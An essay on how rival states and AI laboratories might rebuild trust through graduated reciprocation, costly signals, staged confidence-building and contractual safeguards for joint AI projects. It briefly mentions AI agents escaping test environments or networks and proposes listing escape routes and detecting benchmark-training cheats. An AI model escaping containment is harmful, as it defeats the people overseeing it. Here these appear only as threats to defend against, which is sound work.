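In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to run "an arms race in reverse". He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a policy of reducing tension and then takes a step by itself, large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites the rival to respond but doesn't say how, because a tense rival would probably find any specific demand excessive.

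If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the first side continues with small steps for a while, since the rival may suspect a trick. If the rival does something hostile, the first side responds firmly enough not to look weak but continues the policy. Osgood's rules, quoted in the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), also call for steps in several fields, including science and trade.

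In an American version for AI, Washington might begin by promising to tell Beijing, for one year, whenever an American company's AI agent accidentally enters a Chinese network. Washington would do this whether or not Beijing did the same. China might respond with a matching promise or a different step, such as faster export permits for certain minerals.

The usual historical test of whether rivals can rebuild trust is what the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963. In a speech on 10 June, months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) describes what followed. The Soviet Union paused its own tests without a formal announcement. Within ten days the two governments agreed on the hotline, and within about six weeks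 they had completed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Over the next months each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and withdrew some troops from the front lines in Central Europe. They consulted informally about these steps but did not verify them.

The sequence fits Osgood's theory well, though it is unclear how far Kennedy was following it. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says he knew Osgood's book. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, heard of GRIT only many years later and said Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. A bigger problem with using the sequence to test the theory is that the missile crisis had just given both leaders a strong reason to reduce tension by any method.

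The exchange slowed that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in the magazine, blamed West German objections and the approaching American election. He thought it also slowed because Moscow had begun to offer steps of its own, which Washington hadn't foreseen having to match to avoid spoiling the mood. According to the Belfer Center article, Etzioni overlooked further steps under President Johnson.

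Neither side had given up much. Both could still test bombs underground, so even a government with hostile plans might have taken most of the same steps.

### Kydd's costly signals

The American political scientist Andrew Kydd addressed this weakness by asking which friendly acts a hostile state would refuse to imitate. He called these acts costly signals. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains his model. Two states interact twice, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign state prefers joint cooperation to exploiting its partner, while a hostile state prefers exploitation. The second interaction usually matters more.

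If too little is at stake in the first interaction, a hostile state will cooperate so that it can cheat later, when it would gain more. If too much is at stake, even a benign state will be afraid to cooperate. Kydd showed mathematically that there is always a level of stakes in between at which only benign states cooperate, however little they trust each other at the start. This level is lower when states trust each other less, so they need to start with a smaller step.

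Kydd's historical test was the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks, so Western governments learned more about Gorbachev's intentions from the announcement than they would have from another peace speech.

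The statistical evidence from that period gives less support to theories of signalling. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff found that Gorbachev's rise to power was largely responsible for the improvement in relations. His rise also made unilateral Soviet steps possible, but hostile behaviour outweighed their effect. On this reading, the change of Soviet leader mattered most, and no American confidence-building policy could have arranged it.

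Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory with 321 people, nearly all students. The researchers paired them at random and secretly gave each either benign or hostile incentives. Each player knew only the chance that the partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second.

When first-round stakes were lowest, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 per cent of those moves, but many benign players no longer dared to cooperate. Pairs of benign players did best in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate, as Kydd predicted.

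But low initial trust did far more damage than his model predicts. When players knew that only a third of partners were benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even after a first round with middling stakes. A player who was cheated in the second round ended up 33 cents worse off than if both had refused. Governments have more expert advice than these students had, but they also have much more to lose, so it would be unwise to expect them to do better.

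### How many good projects does it take?

A short calculation shows how slowly trust might return. Suppose an honest state values a joint AI project at 3 if both sides cooperate. If it cheats a partner who cooperates, it gets 2, because it gains something but loses the joint result. If neither cooperates, each gets 0. If it cooperates and the partner cheats, it loses L.

The state thinks there is a chance p that the partner is honest and will cooperate. It expects a dishonest partner to cheat. Cooperating is then worth 3p − L(1 − p) on average, while cheating is worth 2p. The state should therefore cooperate if:

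p / (1 − p) ≥ L

The left side is the odds that the partner is honest. If L is 4, the odds must be at least four to one, so p must be at least 0.8.

Say p, the probability that a partner is honest, starts at 0.3. The two sides try some small tasks. An honest partner completes each task as promised with probability 0.9, failing sometimes because a key engineer leaves or a permit arrives late. A dishonest partner does so with probability 0.3. An honest partner is three times as likely to complete a task, so each completed task triples the odds that the partner is honest.

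| Tasks completed | Chance that the partner is honest | Largest loss L worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 11.57 |

After two tasks the state is just below 0.8, so the large project becomes reasonable only after a third. The last column quantifies Osgood's advice to increase the risk gradually.

Shrinking a project doesn't by itself make it safe enough to start with. If every gain and loss is a tenth as large, their ratio is unchanged, so the state still needs the same p. At p = 0.3, cheating on the first task has to do unusually little damage relative to the gains from cooperating. Otherwise the state must accept a poor bet for the sake of what it learns, as Kydd's benign states do.

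A failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. In this example, dishonest partners fail seven times as often as honest ones (0.7 against 0.1), so one failure divides the odds that a partner is honest by seven. After two good tasks, a failure would lower p from 0.79 to 0.36, close to its starting value. Yet an honest partner has a 27 per cent chance of failing at least once in three tasks, so a rule that ended the partnership at the first failure would exclude many honest partners.

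### When good behaviour proves nothing

The calculation assumes that dishonest partners misbehave on small tasks, but a clever one would wait until the stakes were higher. If it completed small tasks as reliably as an honest partner, each success would be equally likely from either kind of partner, and p would stay at 0.3 however many it completed.

The danger is that the other side wouldn't know this. After three tasks, it would calculate a p of 0.92 and expect the large project to be worth about 2.4, when the true p of 0.3 would make it worth −1.9. Even if dishonest partners completed small tasks slightly less often, with a probability of 0.8, reaching the threshold would take 19 successes, or more than nine years at two tasks a year.

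A trial meant to reveal motives therefore has to include something a dishonest partner would like to take. The subjects that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest are poorly suited to such a trial. Two governments could exchange public checklists for decades without learning whether either would steal a secret, although the contents of the checklists might still make the exchange worthwhile.

A better trial might use 200 unpublished test tasks for AI agents. One laboratory would share them with another, which would promise not to train its models on them. The second laboratory would have a reason to break its promise, since training on the tasks would raise its models' scores, but the damage would be limited because the first could write new tasks. The first laboratory could later test its partner's model on both the shared tasks and new ones of similar difficulty. A much higher score on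 the shared tasks would suggest cheating, though training on only a few of them might escape detection.

Under the formula, states can also cooperate without first repairing trust. If a large project can be designed so that the loss from being cheated is 0.4 instead of 4, an honest state can join when p is 0.3. Most practical safeguards reduce this loss by limiting what a partner could take or damage.

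### Safeguards for a joint project

Suppose a European laboratory and a Chinese one want to build a test environment that AI agents can't escape from. They could divide the work into tasks that are each useful on their own. Each laboratory would first list known escape routes. One would then build the network barrier while the other built a log that an agent can't alter, and each would try to break the other's part. If the project ended after the lists, both would have gained something without losing much.

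The contract should state who owns what. ITER's distinction between old knowledge and new inventions would work here. Each laboratory would keep the software it brought, and both could use and publish whatever they made together. The contract should also specify who decides on publication and what happens if the laboratories disagree. These clauses would protect European know-how and give the Chinese laboratory the defined rights that China lacked in Galileo.

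Both sides should disclose the same things at the same time, including their scientists' other employers, their funding and any military or intelligence links. MERICS describes a Chinese professor at the University of Copenhagen who published research with a member of the Chinese military without telling the university about the connection. They studied drugs to prevent brain damage at high altitude, a subject that interests the Chinese military because it operates in Tibet. A disclosure rule would have required the professor to declare the connection. The European laboratory would have to declare any defence contracts too, or the Chinese would see the rule as another form of screening aimed at them.

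The laboratories could list the controlled items that must stay out of the project, such as model weights and unpublished software flaws. An export-control officer on each side would rule on doubtful items within 30 days, before anyone shared them. This would mainly address Western fears of a leak, but it would also keep Chinese researchers from building their work around something that the partner's government later forbids.

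A neutral host could run the shared computers and keep the records. Singapore is a plausible choice, because it has already led joint tests of AI agents and its officials deal with both sides. But it belongs to the international testing network that excludes China, and under the November rule advanced chips going there need an American licence. A project in Singapore that required a lot of computing power would therefore still depend on Washington, though one that needed only a few ordinary machines would have more freedom.

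The partners should review the project every six months or so to check whether its results have become useful for something more dangerous and whether either laboratory has acquired new military customers. MERICS goes further and wants intelligence services and China specialists to help manage the risks of large projects. Their knowledge would help Europeans check a partner before signing, but if they took part in the project itself, the Chinese laboratory would have good reason to suspect spying.

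Finally, the contract needs consequences that match the offence. A late report might delay the next task, and a scientist found to have a hidden military link might be removed. Taking controlled material would end the project. New sanctions or a diplomatic quarrel would pause the project for 90 days instead of cancelling it immediately. A partner that left would return confidential data, pay for unfinished work and keep the rights to results it had already earned.

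| Safeguard | Western complaint it answers | Chinese complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small, divisible tasks | A partner can take a lot at once | Work is wasted when politics ends a project |
| Written rights to results | Know-how moves without permission | "Partnership" brings no definite rights |
| Equal disclosure | Partners hide military links | Only Chinese scientists face questions |
| Separate handling of controlled items | Sensitive technology leaks | Rules change after work has begun |
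| Neutral host | Records are out of reach in China | The West controls access |
| Review dates | A harmless subject becomes dangerous | Reviews happen suddenly and in secret |
| Agreed consequences and exit | Cheating costs nothing | One side can expel the other at will |

These safeguards do little about the largest grievances. A contract between laboratories can't lift chip controls, take a company off the Entity List or settle who distilled whose model. The laboratories also can't bind their own governments. The Chinese laboratory can't promise that officials will never ask for the results, and Anthropic's experience in June 2026 showed that the US government can cut off foreign users overnight.

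### Can governments do the same in stages?

In di Carlo's collection, Aurelio Insisa of the Italian institute IAI describes how Europe's confidence-building measures grew in stages during the Cold War. The Helsinki agreement of 1975 made military activities more open but could not stop a government from using that openness to create "false confidence". This is the same problem as the dishonest partner who waits. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 added formal notice of exercises and access to military sites. In 1990 the Vienna agreement began to discourage exercises that could hide a surprise attack.

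AI talks could follow a similar order. The two governments would start by notifying each other of incidents, then let observers watch selected safety tests, and only later discuss limits on the most dangerous tests. Each stage would be useful even if the next never happened. Treasury Secretary Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices would fit between the first two stages, because it requires more explanation than a notice but doesn't require visits.

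*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes building up in stages, but towards a far more demanding goal. The United States and China would lead a ban on AI training above 10^24 operations, and countries would have to put any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored site. The plan is meant for governments that distrust each other, so it relies heavily on checks. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist and that inspections could leak secrets. For now, the staged approach is more useful than the final goal, because the two governments are still setting up a way to report accidents.

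The main argument against rebuilding trust slowly is that there may not be enough time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to between a third and a sixtieth each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, it would fall to a twenty-seventh in three years. The fifteen years from Helsinki to Vienna would be far too long if small, hidden groups of chips could soon train dangerous models. Barnett adds that once a company has trained such a model, it may be impossible to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

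Barnett also thinks that a state that slows its AI development risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires mutual verification. This limits what Osgood's method can do for AI. A government can safely promise incident notices first, but it can't safely stop training its best models and hope that its rival follows. The two sides could shorten the process by developing verification tools now, while they still disagree about what to limit.

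#### Promising not to use an advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. If rivals believed that the United States would soon have that ability, they might attack to prevent it.

Trust is hard to rebuild partly because a state's behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would act after a large shift in power. In the worked example, the honest state cooperates because joint work is worth 3 to it and cheating only 2. If new AI abilities raised the value of cheating to 4, the same state would prefer to cheat, even though nobody in it had become less honest.

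Leaders also change, so a Chinese official might believe one American president's promise and still worry about the next president. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. If they are right, earlier good conduct by the United States would offer China little protection.

They are more hopeful about cases in which rivals are unsure whether AI will bring such an advantage, or whether America would abuse it. A modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack in those cases. That seems reasonable, but a promise that only slightly reduces the fear of war wouldn't justify sharing sensitive research. The paper also discusses only American restraint, while China's neighbours would want similar promises from Beijing.

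### Would Europe's approach suit AI?

Long and Insisa disagree about whether Europe and China need confidence-building measures. Long thinks such measures are for military adversaries, which Europe and China are not, and that their existing dialogues are sufficient. One of those dialogues, on export controls, could already help with technology disputes, and in July 2025 the two sides agreed to upgrade it. Each imposes controls that the other dislikes, so they could promise to give notice of new ones. Chinese laboratories and European factories that depend on Chinese rare earths would then have time to adjust.

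Insisa wants Europe and China to work together on confidence-building measures in third-party conflicts, such as those in Sudan and the Sahel, because China has no core interests at stake there. He argues that the main benefit would be contact between Europe and China, even if the measures failed. In the best case, cooperation would spread to other subjects.

His own example of the ASEAN Regional Forum gives some reason for doubt. The forum, which brings China and the EU together with Southeast Asian countries and others, had early successes with disaster-relief exercises and other modest measures. But that cooperation did not spread to the harder subject of China's maritime claims, where the forum stalled. Similarly, European and Chinese officials who worked together in Sudan might learn to deal with each other politely, but they would find out almost nothing about whether a laboratory would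 keep AI test data private. A small AI project would test this more directly.

### What if mistrust isn't the problem?

All these methods assume that both sides would cooperate if they trusted each other. A sceptic can reply that Washington wants to stay ahead in AI, Beijing wants to catch up, and each already understands the other. If a state in the worked example values joint work at 1 and cheating at 2, it will refuse to cooperate even if p is 1, because it gains more by cheating a partner it trusts completely.

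By May 1955, American and Soviet negotiators were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) concludes from declassified documents that the United States didn't want an agreement at that time. Game theorists call such a situation Deadlock, and friendly gestures can't solve it. President Eisenhower made his Open Skies offer two months later, so a government can propose to build confidence while it avoids a treaty that is nearly ready.

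But the United States and the Soviet Union, which failed to reach agreement in 1955, signed a test ban in 1963. They still disagreed about underground tests, so they left those out and banned the rest. Rivals who are deadlocked over a whole subject may still share an interest in part of it. Washington and Beijing may never agree on who should lead in AI, but neither gains if an escaped AI agent shuts down a hospital. Evangelista also stresses domestic politics, which can change what a government wants. Chinese officials who had dismissed runaway AI as academic in 2024 were considering new talks about it two years later.

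Small steps can also help show whether the sceptic is right that interests, rather than mistrust, are the obstacle. If Beijing offered to notify Washington of accidents and Washington refused to do the same, even though it had almost nothing to lose by agreeing, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the sceptic was right. One refusal might only mean that some department was slow or feared a trap, but repeated refusals of different offers would be much harder to explain as mistrust.
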